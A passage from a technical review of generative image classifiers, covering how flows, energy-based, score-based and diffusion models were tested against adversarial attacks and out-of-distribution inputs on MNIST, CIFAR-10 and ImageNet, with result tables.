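With base-2 logarithms, these are the numbers of bits needed to encode the image and then its label. A model that gives all ten classes equal probability needs log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, for the label. A good model of CIFAR-10 needs about 3.5 bits for each of the 3,072 pixel values, or roughly 10,700 bits for the image. The label therefore accounts for about 0.03% of the total, and a slight improvement in predicting textures saves far more bits than distinguishing cats from dogs.

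Fetaya and colleagues measured the effect with Glow, a normalising flow, in which they gave each class its own Gaussian distribution in the latent space. They compared training on likelihood alone with two alternatives. One divides the image term by the number of pixel values, which gives the label about 3,000 times more weight on CIFAR-10. The other reserves a small part of the latent vector for the label.

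| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST bits per value | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 bits per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood alone | 96.9% | 0.95 | 56.8% | 3.47 |
| Extra weight on the label | 99.0% | 1.10 | 83.2% | 3.54 |
| Separate part for the label | 99.3% | 1.00 | 84.0% | 3.53 |

On CIFAR-10, extra weight on the label raised accuracy by 26 points but worsened the likelihood by 0.07 bits per value. That is about 215 bits per image, or about 65 times the information in the label. The same trade-off appears in PixelCNN++, a later version of the PixelCNN, which is not a flow. It was 25% accurate when trained on likelihood alone and 86% accurate with extra weight on the label, again with a worse likelihood.

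The same imbalance weakens rejection rules. To be 99.999% sure of one label out of ten, a classifier needs that label to score only about 20 bits better than each of the others. The likelihoods of real images differ from one another by much more than this, so a photograph of a cat can have an ordinary likelihood even when the model scores it as a dog. Fetaya and colleagues confirmed that their models could not recognise test images as outliers when each was paired with its highest-scoring wrong label. This is a serious problem for the logit rule of deep Bayes, which tries to detect wrong labels by looking for such outliers.

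### Attacking the classifier and the detector

Fetaya and colleagues then used the gradient-based Carlini–Wagner attack and the Boundary Attack against the two more accurate kinds of Glow model, combined with a likelihood threshold. The MNIST threshold accepted every genuine test image, but the CIFAR-10 threshold accepted only 78.6%.

Each attack also had a version aimed at the detector. The Boundary Attack's version treated "not an image" as an eleventh class. The attack normally starts from random noise, which the detector rejects, so this version started from a real image of the attacker's target class.

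The table shows the share of attacks that produced a wrong label and passed the detector. The two figures in each cell are for the model with extra weight on the label and the model with a separate part for the label.

| Attack | MNIST, L2 limit 1.5 | CIFAR-10, L2 limit 0.13 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, ignoring the detector | 0%, 1% | 0%, 0% |
| Carlini–Wagner, aimed at the detector | 17%, 14% | 6%, 3% |
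| Boundary Attack, ignoring the detector | 43%, 36% | 67%, 72% |
| Boundary Attack, aimed at the detector | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |

The 0% for MNIST in the last row does not mean that the digit classifier is safe, because the ordinary Boundary Attack got past both the classifier and the detector about 40% of the time. Without the detector, the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled both MNIST models every time, at a perturbation size where ABS had kept 80% accuracy. The CIFAR-10 result is clearer. The detector rejected about a fifth of genuine photographs but none of the adversarial ones from the strongest attack, whose perturbations were tiny. Testing with the gradient attack alone would have given a very misleading impression of security.

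To find out why the detector-aware Boundary Attack behaved so differently on the two datasets, Fetaya and colleagues examined the images along its path by blending pairs of real images from different classes, pixel by pixel, in varying proportions. A halfway blend of two digits is not a digit, and the MNIST model usually gave it a low likelihood. Only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs stayed above the threshold all the way from one image to the other. For CIFAR-10, all the blends of 1,179 pairs passed as real, and on average they had a slightly higher likelihood than the real photographs. An attack that starts from a photograph of a dog can therefore move towards a photograph of a cat without entering a region that the detector rejects.

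A further experiment suggested that the cause was detail unrelated to the class, rather than the size of the images, the use of colour or the difficulty of telling the classes apart. Fetaya and colleagues replaced the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. The model still classified the digits with 98% accuracy, but the whole images were harder to model than those in CIFAR-10, at 4.58 bits per value, and blended images again had likelihoods as high as real ones.

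On plain MNIST, knowing the digit is enough to predict most pixels, but knowing that a photograph shows a cat does not determine the cat's position, pose or background. High accuracy therefore does not imply that the model assigns low density to the regions between classes. The background experiment tested blends rather than attacks, so it explains the likelihood's failure more directly than the Boundary Attack's success.

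### High likelihood for unfamiliar images

The detector also depends on unfamiliar images having low likelihoods, but Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that they often don't. After training on CIFAR-10, Glow encoded new CIFAR-10 images at 3.46 bits per value but photographs of house numbers from SVHN at only 2.39, which means it gave the house numbers higher likelihoods. The difference is about 3,300 bits per image, so a threshold that accepted most CIFAR-10 images would accept nearly all the house numbers too.

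A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing. PixelCNNs and VAEs had the same problem, and averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models did not fix it. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihoods, at 0.59 bits per value. The effect works in only one direction, as a model trained on house numbers does not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images.

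This can happen even when the model is exact. Suppose the data are Gaussian, with 3,072 independent values, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The log-density of a point is then a constant minus half its squared length, so the density is highest at the origin. Points from another dataset with the same mean but variance 0.8 have a squared length of about 2,458 instead of 3,072, so their log-density is about 307 nats higher. Yet a sample from the original distribution would almost never be that short, because 2,458 is about eight standard deviations below the usual squared length. A point can have high density without being typical, since the region of high density may have very little volume.

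Nalisnick and colleagues derived a similar result for a restricted kind of flow whose volume factor is the same for every image. If two datasets have equal means, the difference in their average log-likelihoods is approximately

½ Tr[ H (Σ_new − Σ_train) ],

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the log-density and the Σ terms are the covariances of the datasets. In these flows H is negative and Σ_new is smaller for house numbers, so the product is positive and the unfamiliar images score higher. The derivation is only approximate and does not cover ordinary Glow. It did correctly predict that reducing an image's contrast raises its likelihood. Blending two photographs also reduces contrast, which probably explains part of the result on CIFAR-10 blends.

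This helps reconcile the high likelihoods of the house-number images with Song and colleagues' finding that adversarial images have low likelihoods. Noise adds detail that takes many bits to encode, while smooth images need few. In both cases the likelihood seems to depend more on low-level texture than on what the image shows.

Nalisnick and colleagues mention other scores and training methods that make generative models better at detecting strange inputs, but these can have weaknesses of their own. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) tested likelihood-ratio scores, which compare the likelihoods from two models, on house numbers of varying brightness. It measured the chance that the detector scores a random house number as stranger than a random CIFAR-10 image. One version of the score achieved 95% at normal brightness but only 31%, which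 is worse than guessing, when the house numbers were 1.8 times as bright. Another version stayed at 89% at that higher brightness but fell to 65% for very dark images.

### When the best possible classifier is vulnerable

All the failures so far could come from errors in the model. Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, removed that source of failure by studying data whose exact distribution is known. Bayes' rule then gives the Bayes-optimal classifier, which no other classifier can beat on unaltered inputs. A generative classifier with a perfect model would be this classifier.

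This classifier's robustness depends on how the classes vary. If both are Gaussians with the same small spread in every direction, the boundary lies halfway between their centres, and almost every point is safe from perturbations smaller than half the distance between those centres. Richardson and Weiss prove a similar result for classes made up of many thin, nearly flat pieces, a rough model of an image manifold. If the noise around every piece is equally small and the pieces vary equally within their own planes, perturbations are safe up to half the smallest distance between pieces of different classes. This matches the (d − r)/2 bound for ABS when the reconstruction error r is close to zero. Neither result depends on the number of dimensions, so high dimension alone does not make a classifier vulnerable.

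The outcome is very different when one class varies much less than the other in some direction. Suppose that in one direction t, class A has standard deviation 0.01 and class B has standard deviation 1, both centred at zero. Suppose also that everything else in the image favours A by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. The label changes when

t² = 2 (100 + log 100) / (1/0.01² − 1) ≈ 0.021,

so moving the image by about 0.145 in this direction is enough to overturn all the other evidence. If class A's standard deviation were 0.001, a move of about 0.015 would be enough. As it shrinks to zero, almost every point of class A comes arbitrarily close to the boundary.

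The new label is correct according to the statistics of the data, because class A almost never produces such a value of t. A person would see no change in the image and call the new label a mistake. Better modelling cannot remove this disagreement, because even an exact model produces it. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) distinguishes the Bayes classifier, which minimises errors on unaltered inputs, from an adversarial Bayes classifier, which minimises errors under attack. A perfect generative model combined with Bayes' rule gives only the Bayes classifier, although the two classifiers' boundaries are often close together.

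Richardson and Weiss tested the theory on 15 artificial datasets of faces and digits. They fitted mixtures of Gaussians to real images and drew new images from the mixtures, so they could calculate the optimal classifier directly. For male and female faces with equal noise everywhere, fooling this classifier took an average L2 change of 3.3, which was plainly visible. When they added one much noisier component to each class, the average change needed fell to 0.9, which was nearly invisible.

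They also trained ordinary convolutional networks on the datasets with equal noise, where a robust classifier was known to exist. On all 15 datasets, the network labeled images accurately but was easy to fool. For smiling and unsmiling faces, the average size of a change that fooled the classifier was 3.14 for the optimal classifier and 0.86 for the network. Training on up to a million images made no significant difference. A support vector machine that compares images by distance reached 2.23 on the same data. The network's weakness here came from how it learned, not from the data. This gives some support to the hope for generative classifiers, since an exact model would have been robust. But the only generative classifier in the comparison had the exact distribution, so the experiments do not show how close a learned one would come to that robustness.

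For real photographs, nobody knows the exact distribution, so it is harder to separate the two causes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, estimated the part due to the data by assuming that a generator had produced the images. Suppose a perturbation of size ε in the image corresponds to a move of at least ε/L in the latent vector, where L limits how fast the generated image changes. Then a classifier with error rate α in every class has an error rate under attack of at least about

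Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/L).

With 5% clean error and ε/L = 1, a classifier must have at least 26% robust error, so its robust accuracy can be at most 74%. For images from GANs trained on MNIST and ImageNet, the limit on robust accuracy was far above what the best adversarially trained networks achieved, so the geometry captured by the bound does not explain their failures. However, the limit is only an upper bound, and there may be no robust classifier close to it.

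### Whether the training objective is to blame

Fetaya and colleagues blamed their models' failures mainly on maximum likelihood rather than on generative classification itself. They cited ABS's results on MNIST to show that a generative classifier can be very robust. Maximum likelihood gives the label almost no weight. It also penalises a model heavily for giving real images too little density, but only lightly for spreading some density over images that never occur, such as blends of two photographs. An objective that penalised this spreading more strongly might separate the classes better. Fetaya and colleagues tried to achieve this by combining a flow with GAN training, but found it very hard to train.

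Changing the objective raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 57% to 83%, which gives the reply some support. But the Boundary Attack defeated the models with the improved objectives every time, so giving the label more weight was not enough to make them robust. ABS also fits the reply poorly, because its VAEs learned by maximising a lower bound on the likelihood. Its success must owe something to the simplicity of MNIST or to the way it searches for a label.

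A different measure of average closeness would not guarantee robustness either. In the counter-example, the divergence is tiny in both directions, so the vulnerable model would score almost perfectly on an objective based on either one. When the classes vary as unequally as in Richardson and Weiss's noisy datasets, the classifier would be fragile even if training recovered the exact distribution. The reply is most plausible for failures caused by model error. Testing it required generative classifiers trained on photographs in other ways, which the energy-based and score-based models of the following years provided.

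## 2019 to 2022: flow, energy-based and score-based classifiers on natural images

ABS labelled only 54% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so its robustness on MNIST was weak evidence that the approach would be robust on photographs. Between 2019 and 2022, several groups built generative classifiers that were nearly as accurate as ordinary networks on natural images. They could then test whether these better models were also robust.

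Ju and Wagner's E-ABS (2020) stayed closest to ABS and extended it to harder datasets. *Generative Models as a Robust Alternative for Image Classification*, a Berkeley thesis on the same problem, describes two obstacles. The first is that an overly powerful generator can reproduce images from outside its training distribution, as the 2017 generator for the digit 8 did when it drew a 5. The second is measuring how similar two images are, which proved critical on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The methods in the thesis extended generative classifiers from digits to structured colour images, and a new similarity metric significantly improved the classifiers on more complex images.

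Progress was uneven. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues, 2021) listed MNIST and SVHN among the datasets on which generative classifiers had proved robust, but no datasets of more complex natural images. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, but the shape of a digit still determines the label.

### Reading a density from a classifier's outputs

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, started from an ordinary classifier. Such a network gives each class y a score f_y(x), called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities:

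p(y|x) = exp f_y(x) / Σ_c exp f_c(x).

Adding the same number to every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged. The joint energy-based model, or JEM, uses this spare freedom to represent the density of the image:

p(x, y) = exp f_y(x) / Z and p(x) = Σ_c exp f_c(x) / Z.

Nobody can compute Z, an integral over all possible images, but it is the same for every image and class, so it cancels when one compares two labels or two images. Suppose one image has logits (5, 1, 0) and another has (15, 11, 10). Both get the first label with 97.6% probability, but the second image's density is e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as high.

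Ordinary training does not fit this density to the data, so JEM maximises log p(x) + log p(y|x). The log p(y|x) term is the usual classification objective. The log p(x) term raises the density of real images and lowers that of images the model generates. To generate an image, JEM starts from noise or an earlier generated image and takes 20 steps towards higher density, adding a little random noise at each one. With so few steps, the samples are only approximate, which biases the log p(x) term but not the log p(y|x) term. When Grathwohl and colleagues trained on log p(x|y) instead, CIFAR-10 accuracy was only 30.1%.

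JEM reached 92.9% accuracy, compared with 95.8% for a standard network of the same family. Much of that gap came from removing batch normalisation, a common training aid, since this change alone lowered the standard network's accuracy to 93.6%. Adding a density therefore lowered accuracy by less than one point, though training regularly diverged and had to start again with different settings.

JEM's density was only moderately useful for rejecting strange inputs. It ranked a random CIFAR-10 image above a random image of a house number 67% of the time, compared with 5% for Glow's density. However, an ordinary network's highest label probability did so 93% of the time. JEM's density was better than that score at rejecting photographs of faces, by 75% to 62%, but worse on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with other classes.

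Grathwohl and colleagues tested JEM on adversarial inputs both directly and with a refinement step. Refinement runs the sampling procedure for one or ten steps from the input before labelling it, to try to move a perturbed image back to a region of higher density. They attacked 300 images with L2 and L-infinity perturbations. Their PGD attack had 40 iterations and 20 random restarts, used gradients through the refinement steps, and averaged over five random runs. They also tried the Boundary and Pointwise attacks, which need no gradients.

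JEM was considerably more robust than the ordinary network even without refinement, and more refinement steps made it more robust still. At many perturbation sizes it was less robust than networks adversarially trained against the same kind of perturbation. Grathwohl and colleagues reported these results as curves, not as accuracies at standard perturbation limits.

PGD did better than the gradient-free attacks, and the researchers took this as evidence that refinement was not masking the gradient. As with deep Bayes, the result shows that the gradient was of some use, but not that the attack was close to the best possible. They also expected more than ten refinement steps to help, but did not have enough compute to attack that version.

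An older energy-based model in the same comparison had only 49.1% clean accuracy but was more robust than JEM to L-infinity perturbations above about 12/255, so even among energy-based models the more accurate classifier was not always the more robust one.

### An invertible classifier on ImageNet

The most ambitious test of a flow was on ImageNet. Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, built an invertible network with a layout similar to ResNet-50, a standard discriminative network, at about twice the computation. It maps an image x to a latent vector f(x) of the same size, where each class has a Gaussian with unit variance around its own centre μ_y. The log-likelihood is

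log p(x|y) = −½‖f(x) − μ_y‖² + log|det J(x)| + constant,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f.

The determinant is the same for every class, so with equally common classes the network picks the class whose centre is nearest to f(x). Because the Gaussians have equal variance, the log-odds between two classes are linear in f(x), as in the example with two bell curves, and have the same form as in the last layer of an ordinary network. The rule for choosing a label provides no special protection, so any advantage must come from how generative training shapes f.

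That training follows the information bottleneck principle, which favours latent vectors that contain much information about the label and little about the rest of the image. An invertible network preserves all information, so the method adds slight noise to the input to make the objective well defined. In practice, the loss is L_X + βL_Y, where L_X fits the images to the mixture of Gaussians and L_Y rewards correct labels. A larger β gives more weight to classification.

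Mackowiak and colleagues used the Carlini–Wagner method to attack 200 test images, targeting a randomly chosen wrong class for each. The table gives clean accuracy, the quality of the density in bits per pixel value (lower is better), the mean size of the perturbation per pixel, and the mean confidence in the wrong label. These results are for attacks that count as successful at any confidence in the wrong label.

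| Model | Clean accuracy | Bits per value | Perturbation | Wrong-label confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, β = 1 | 67.3% | 4.34 | 0.016 | 100% |
| Flow, β = 2 | 71.7% | 6.14 | 0.014 | 99.99% |
| Flow, β = 8 | 74.6% | 12.35 | 0.009 | 72% |
| Flow, label loss only | 76.3% | 47.01 | 0.007 | 61% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | None | 0.008 | 67% |

Every attack in the table succeeded. At β = 1 the perturbation had to be about twice as large as for ResNet-50, but the classifier was ten points less accurate on clean images. As β rose and accuracy approached that of ResNet-50, this advantage disappeared. The attack used one fixed weight to balance perturbation size against success, so it may not have found the smallest successful perturbation for every image.

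The high confidence at β = 1 and β = 2 was a side effect of the attack, which did not optimize for it. As the attack reduced the perturbation, the image moved to a part of the latent space where the model assigned even higher confidence to the wrong label. Confidence depends on the difference between squared distances to the centres, so it can be highest far from all of them, as at x = 10 in the example with two bell curves. Low confidence would have been a less useful warning with this flow than with ResNet-50.

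The flow could also reject images with unusually high or low density. At β = 1, this test ranked an adversarial image as more unusual than a genuine one 92% of the time. An attack that also targeted the test cut this to 75%, but needed about twice as much noise. At β = 2, the same attack lowered the figure from 77% to 37%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

The adaptive attack produced images with visibly lower contrast, although it was not designed to do so. Nalisnick and colleagues had already shown that reducing an image's contrast raises its likelihood, which is a flaw of density models. Here the lower contrast seems to have offset the drop in likelihood caused by the adversarial noise.

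### How a score model gives an exact likelihood

The model of Zimmermann and colleagues estimated density much better and was nearly as accurate as an ordinary network, so it gave the clearest test of whether a good generative model is enough for robustness. It is a type of diffusion model whose network learns the score, the gradient of the log-density of images at each noise level, which points towards more probable images. Rescaling a diffusion model's noise prediction and flipping its sign gives the score.

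Generation normally uses random steps, but there is also a deterministic path between an image and pure noise. For a candidate label y it follows the equation

dx/dt = v(x, t, y) = f(x, t) − ½ g(t)² s(x, t, y).

Here f and g are fixed functions that describe how the process shrinks the image and adds noise, and s is the learned score. The path starts at the input at t = 0 and ends at a noise vector x_T. Since nothing on it is random, one can keep track of how much it stretches or compresses the space around the image:

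log p(x|y) = log p_T(x_T) + ∫₀ᵀ ∇·v(x_t, t, y) dt.

This is the change-of-variables formula of a flow, with an integral in place of the determinant. The divergence ∇·v is the rate at which a small volume around the image expands. In one dimension, suppose v = a·x and the path doubles every number by time T. The divergence is then the constant a, its integral is aT = log 2, and the density at x is twice the noise density at 2x. The result is exact for the distribution that the equation defines, apart from numerical error in solving it.

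The classifier repeats this calculation for each of the ten labels and picks the label with the highest likelihood. Zimmermann and colleagues first considered a separate model for each class, as in ABS, but training was very unstable and the models overfitted, because each was trained on only a tenth of the data. They therefore used one network with the label as an extra input.

### Near-normal accuracy without much help on corrupted images

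The score-based classifier labelled 95.04% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.42% for an ordinary Wide-ResNet, and encoded images at 3.11 bits per value. The best Glow classifier of Fetaya and colleagues had 84.0% accuracy and encoded images at 3.53 bits per value. Earlier models had gained accuracy only at the expense of likelihood, but this one did better on both.

This weakens Fetaya and colleagues' argument that maximum likelihood gives the label too little weight. The score-based model also learned by maximising likelihood, without extra weight on the label, so the label's small share of the objective does not rule out high accuracy. The argument may still explain why some models learn labels badly.

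Zimmermann and colleagues next tested on CIFAR-10-C, a set of test images altered by ordinary corruptions such as blur, weather effects and compression. To limit computation, they tested their own model on a random tenth of the set.

| Classifier | All corruptions | Without the three kinds of noise |
|---|---|---|
| Score-based classifier | 76.24% | 75.71% |
| Wide-ResNet, simple augmentation | 74.42% | 80.21% |
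| ResNeXt, AugMix augmentation | 89.09% | 90.51% |

The score-based model was slightly ahead of the Wide-ResNet overall, but 4.5 points behind when the noise corruptions were excluded. If the benchmark's 15 types of corruption have equal weight, these figures imply that the score-based model scored about 78% on the noise corruptions and the Wide-ResNet about 51%. A network that learns to remove noise should do well on noisy images, so the overall lead is weak evidence that modelling images helps in general. Data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images, helped much more. In preliminary tests, it also raised the score-based model to about 83%.

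Mackowiak and colleagues likewise found no improvement over ResNet-50 on corrupted ImageNet images. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that generative classifiers gave the best results on five distribution-shift benchmarks. The findings do not conflict, because those benchmarks test whether a classifier relies on misleading cues, such as a background that usually accompanies a class, rather than its resistance to image corruption.

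### Every attacked image got a wrong label

The adversarial test was difficult to run because it needed the gradient of the likelihood with respect to the image. The likelihood's divergence term already contains a derivative of the network, so this gradient requires second derivatives along the whole path. Zimmermann and colleagues computed it with the adjoint method, which solves a second differential equation, and checked it against how much the likelihood changed when they altered the input slightly. One forward and backward pass took about 90 minutes on a powerful graphics processor, so they attacked only 216 images.

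PGD made the classifier mislabel all 216 images, both with L-infinity changes of up to 8/255 and with L2 changes of up to 0.5. The leading adversarially trained network of the time kept at least 66% accuracy in both settings. Although the sample was small, the images were chosen at random, so the classifier's true accuracy under the same attack is very probably below 1.4%.

Earlier work had suggested that score-based models could help with adversarially robust classification. The difference between the results of attacks with and without gradients shows why Zimmermann and colleagues recommended gradient-based attacks wherever possible. Each pass took 90 minutes, so it would have been easy to settle for a gradient-free attack and report a much more favourable figure.

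Fetaya and colleagues had found that their model gave blends of two photographs higher likelihoods than the photographs themselves, a possible cause of the vulnerability. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this by measuring the likelihood at 24 points along the blend for each of 500 pairs, and generally found lower values between the images. Their model was much better in this respect, yet the classifier was still easy to fool, so high likelihood for blends cannot be the only reason for the vulnerability. Because the attack targeted only the label, the experiment does not show whether a rejection rule would have caught the adversarial images.

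Zimmermann and colleagues offered two other explanations. ABS compares images by Euclidean distance, which works reasonably well for centred digits but agrees poorly with human perception on photographs. Euclidean distance also limits how quickly ABS's scores can change, and the score-based likelihood has no comparable limit. At 3.11 bits per value, it assigns about 9,550 bits to an image, so a 1% change in one class's total is about 96 bits, far more than a confident label requires. Nothing in the training prevents a small perturbation from causing such a change for one label but not another.

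The other explanation is the size of the latent vector. ABS represents a digit with eight numbers, which leaves it few ways to fit adversarial noise. The score-based model uses 3,072, one for each pixel value in the image, and can represent any image exactly. Earlier researchers had proposed that a robust generative classifier needs a low-dimensional latent space. The result is consistent with this idea but does not test it, because the two models also differ in almost every other way. Diffusion classifiers later gave a different result with high-dimensional images, by averaging denoising errors over many noisy copies instead of following a single path.

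### Adding adversarial training

If accurate density models are not robust by themselves, one can train them on adversarial inputs. This is a small change from JEM's own training. As Grathwohl and colleagues had pointed out, JEM and adversarial training both use gradients to create images that activate part of the network, then change the weights to reduce that activation.

Yin (2022), in *Generative Robust Classification*, trained ten binary networks on CIFAR-10, one per class. The network for class k learns to give a high output d_k(x) to clean images of its class and a low output to images of the other nine classes that an attack has altered to raise d_k. Yin treats exp d_k(x) as an unnormalised density for class k. The classifier picks the class with the largest d_k(x) + c_k, where c_k corrects for the unknown normalising constant. The learned corrections were all smaller than 0.07 in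 size and raised accuracy only from 88.12% to 88.15%.

Yin compared a generative classifier made of small networks with a single adversarially trained discriminative network of similar total size. With L2 perturbations of up to 0.5, the generative classifier had 72.27% robust accuracy and the discriminative one 70.17%. On clean images, the generative classifier was less accurate, at 88.12% against 90.83%. Its lead in robust accuracy grew with larger perturbations, although its training attacks were limited to 0.3 and the discriminative network's to 0.5.

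A two-point lead is too small to credit to generative modelling. The architectures, training attacks and test attacks all differed, and Yin used the test set to decide when to stop training, which tends to make results look better. For each wrong class k, the test attack on the generative classifier raised d_k without trying to lower the correct class's score. A label changes when a wrong class's score overtakes the correct one, so attacking the difference between them would have been a stronger test. Yin reports that an earlier version, ten times larger than a robust discriminative network, performed much worse than such a network under Tramèr and colleagues' attack.

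It is also unclear how generative the ten networks are. Consider the same training without perturbations. The ideal output of each network is then

d_k(x) = log p(x|k) − log p₀(x),

where p₀ is the average density of the other nine classes. With equally common classes, this equals log [9 p(k|x) / (1 − p(k|x))]. It depends only on the posterior, which says nothing about how familiar the image is. The perturbations change this by teaching the network to give low scores to some images that are not real photographs of any class. But at an L2 size of 0.3 those images stay very close to real ones, so training says little about the density elsewhere.

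Yin provides some evidence that the networks learned more about the classes. Images generated from them were closer to the training data, scoring 50.4 on a standard measure of distance, compared with 61.8 for images from the discriminative network. But a discriminative network with adversarial training can also generate recognisable images. Isolating the effect of the generative objective would require comparing the two objectives with the same architecture, the same training perturbations and equally strong attacks.

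Other work combined adversarial training with JEM. *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling* (2022) used JEM++, a faster and more stable version of JEM, to improve image generation. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) tries to balance classification, robustness and generation in one model. It treats adversarial inputs as lying in low-density regions, to which an energy-based model should give high energy. The model is therefore trained to make adversarial images improbable, whereas the old conjecture was that they would be improbable under any good model of images.

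### Results under different attacks

The results below cannot serve as a ranking, because the datasets, perturbation limits and attacks differ.

| Classifier | Data | Clean accuracy | Attack | Result under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | CIFAR-10 | 92.9% | PGD and gradient-free attacks, L2 and L-infinity, several sizes, 300 images | Better than an ordinary network, below adversarial training at many sizes |
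| Information-bottleneck flow, β = 1 | ImageNet | 67.3% | Carlini–Wagner, L2, no size limit, 200 images | All attacks succeeded, with about twice the perturbation needed for ResNet-50 |
| Score-based classifier | CIFAR-10 | 95.04% | PGD, L-infinity 8/255, 216 images | 0% accuracy |
| Score-based classifier | CIFAR-10 | 95.04% | PGD, L2 0.5, 216 images | 0% accuracy |
| Yin's adversarially trained classifier | CIFAR-10 | 88.12% | PGD against each wrong class, L2 0.5 | 72.27% accuracy |

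By 2022, accuracy was no longer the main obstacle for generative classifiers on CIFAR-10, but higher accuracy had not brought robustness. The most accurate model in the table also had the clearest failure, and the only one with high robust accuracy at a stated perturbation limit was trained on adversarial inputs. JEM is the hardest to judge. Its training made it more robust without using adversarial inputs, but the estimated size of that gain depends on attacks through a computationally intensive random procedure, which can easily miss adversarial inputs that exist.

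## 2023 to 2026: diffusion models used as classifiers

In 2021, an attack made a score-based classifier mislabel every CIFAR-10 image it was tried on. Two years later, closely related classifiers scored each label by how well a diffusion model could remove noise from the input, rather than by following one deterministic path to an exact likelihood. The best-known of them kept 75.67% accuracy under attack, more than the best adversarially trained network in the same comparison, but its lead depends on an attack that used approximate gradients.

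### From denoising errors to a label

A conditional diffusion model receives a label as an extra input when it predicts the noise in an image. The right label should make the prediction easier, since knowing the breed of a dog helps in guessing what lies under the noise. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, turned this into a method that works with existing diffusion models and needs no further training:

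1. Choose a noise level t, draw random noise ε, and mix it with the image to get the noisy image x_t.
2. Run the network on x_t once for each label y to get a prediction ε_θ(x_t, t, y) of the noise.
3. Record the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, y)‖² for each label.
4. Repeat this at many noise levels and compute the average error L_y for each label.
5. Return the label with the smallest average error.

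The ELBO connects these errors to the likelihood. The bound compares the model's distribution at each denoising step with the correct one. Both are Gaussians with the same variance s², so the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is the squared distance between their means divided by 2s². The means differ only because the predicted noise differs from the true noise. Each divergence is therefore a weight times the squared error in the noise, and

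log p(x|y) ≥ −E[w_t ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, y)‖²] + C,

where w_t includes the number of steps and C is a small term that the method ignores. If the classes are equally common, putting the bound in place of the likelihood in Bayes' rule gives

p(y|x) ≈ exp(−L_y) / Σ_c exp(−L_c).

Small differences in error can decide the label. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image has an average error of 0.0500 per dimension under "cat" and 0.0504 under "dog". Over 3,072 dimensions, the totals are 153.60 and 154.83. With every weight set to 1, the gap is 1.23 nats, which gives odds of e^1.23, or 3.4 to 1, in favour of "cat". If all nine other labels had an error of 0.0504, the classifier would still choose "cat", but with a probability of 28%.

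These probabilities depend heavily on the weights. A weight of 10 at every noise level would raise the odds of "cat" over "dog" from 3.4:1 to about 217,000:1 without changing the label. Weights that vary with the noise level can change the label too. Li and colleagues compared weightings on ImageNet, using a diffusion model trained only on that dataset. Equal weights gave 77.5% accuracy, while the weights of the exact variational bound, which bring the score closest to a true likelihood, gave 71.6%.

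At a higher resolution, the equal-weight version reached 79.1% accuracy. On the same images, an ordinary ResNet-101 reached 77.7% and the best discriminative network in the comparison reached 81.2%. The method labelled 88.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when applied to Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model not trained for the task.

### Shared noise and the number of network passes

The prediction error varies far more from one draw of noise to another than from one label to another. Li and colleagues found that even thousands of draws could not separate the labels reliably if each label had its own noise. They therefore used the same noise levels and draws for every label. A draw that is hard to predict is then hard under all labels, so most of the variation cancels when the labels' errors are compared.

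Suppose the total error under each label has a standard deviation of 10 across draws, and the true gap between two labels is 1.23. With separate noise for each label, it takes about 530 draws per label to reduce the standard error of the estimated gap to half the true gap. If sharing the noise reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 1, three draws are enough.

The method needs one network pass for every combination of label and noise draw. With ten labels and 1,000 noise levels, that is 10,000 passes for one image. Li and colleagues reduced the number of passes by trying every label 25 times, keeping the five with the lowest errors, and trying those another 225 times. With 100 classes, this takes 3,625 passes instead of 25,000. Even so, assigning one ImageNet image to one of 1,000 classes with Stable Diffusion took about 1,000 seconds.

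An attack repeats this computation at every gradient step. One hundred steps against the ten-label classifier would take a million forward passes per image, plus the backward passes. Most robustness tests of diffusion classifiers have therefore used a few hundred images.

### The Robust Diffusion Classifier

Li and colleagues did not test their method against attacks. At about the same time, Chen, Dong and colleagues developed a similar classifier to resist such attacks, described in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2024; first version 2023).

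They began with an ideal case, the diffusion model with the lowest possible denoising error on the training and test images together. For this model one can write down the score of class y:

f_y(x) = −E[ (α_t/σ_t²) ‖Σ_i s_i (x − x⁽ⁱ⁾)‖² ].

The sum runs over the known images x⁽ⁱ⁾ of the class, s_i is the probability that the noisy input came from x⁽ⁱ⁾, and α_t/σ_t² is the ratio of signal to noise. The ideal classifier picks the class whose images lie closest to the input, much like a nearest-neighbour classifier. It kept 100% accuracy under attack, which Chen and colleagues took as evidence that accurate density estimation makes a classifier robust.

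This result is weaker than it looks, because the ideal model has memorised the test images. An L-infinity change of 8/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image by an L2 distance of at most 1.74, so the altered image stays close to its stored original. A real model must label images it has never seen. The trained diffusion classifier's accuracy fell from 93.55% on clean images to 35.94% under L-infinity changes of up to 8/255, and to 76.95% under L2 changes of up to 0.5.

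Chen and colleagues found that the trained model had much larger denoising errors on adversarial images than the ideal one. They therefore added a step that changes the input before classifying it:

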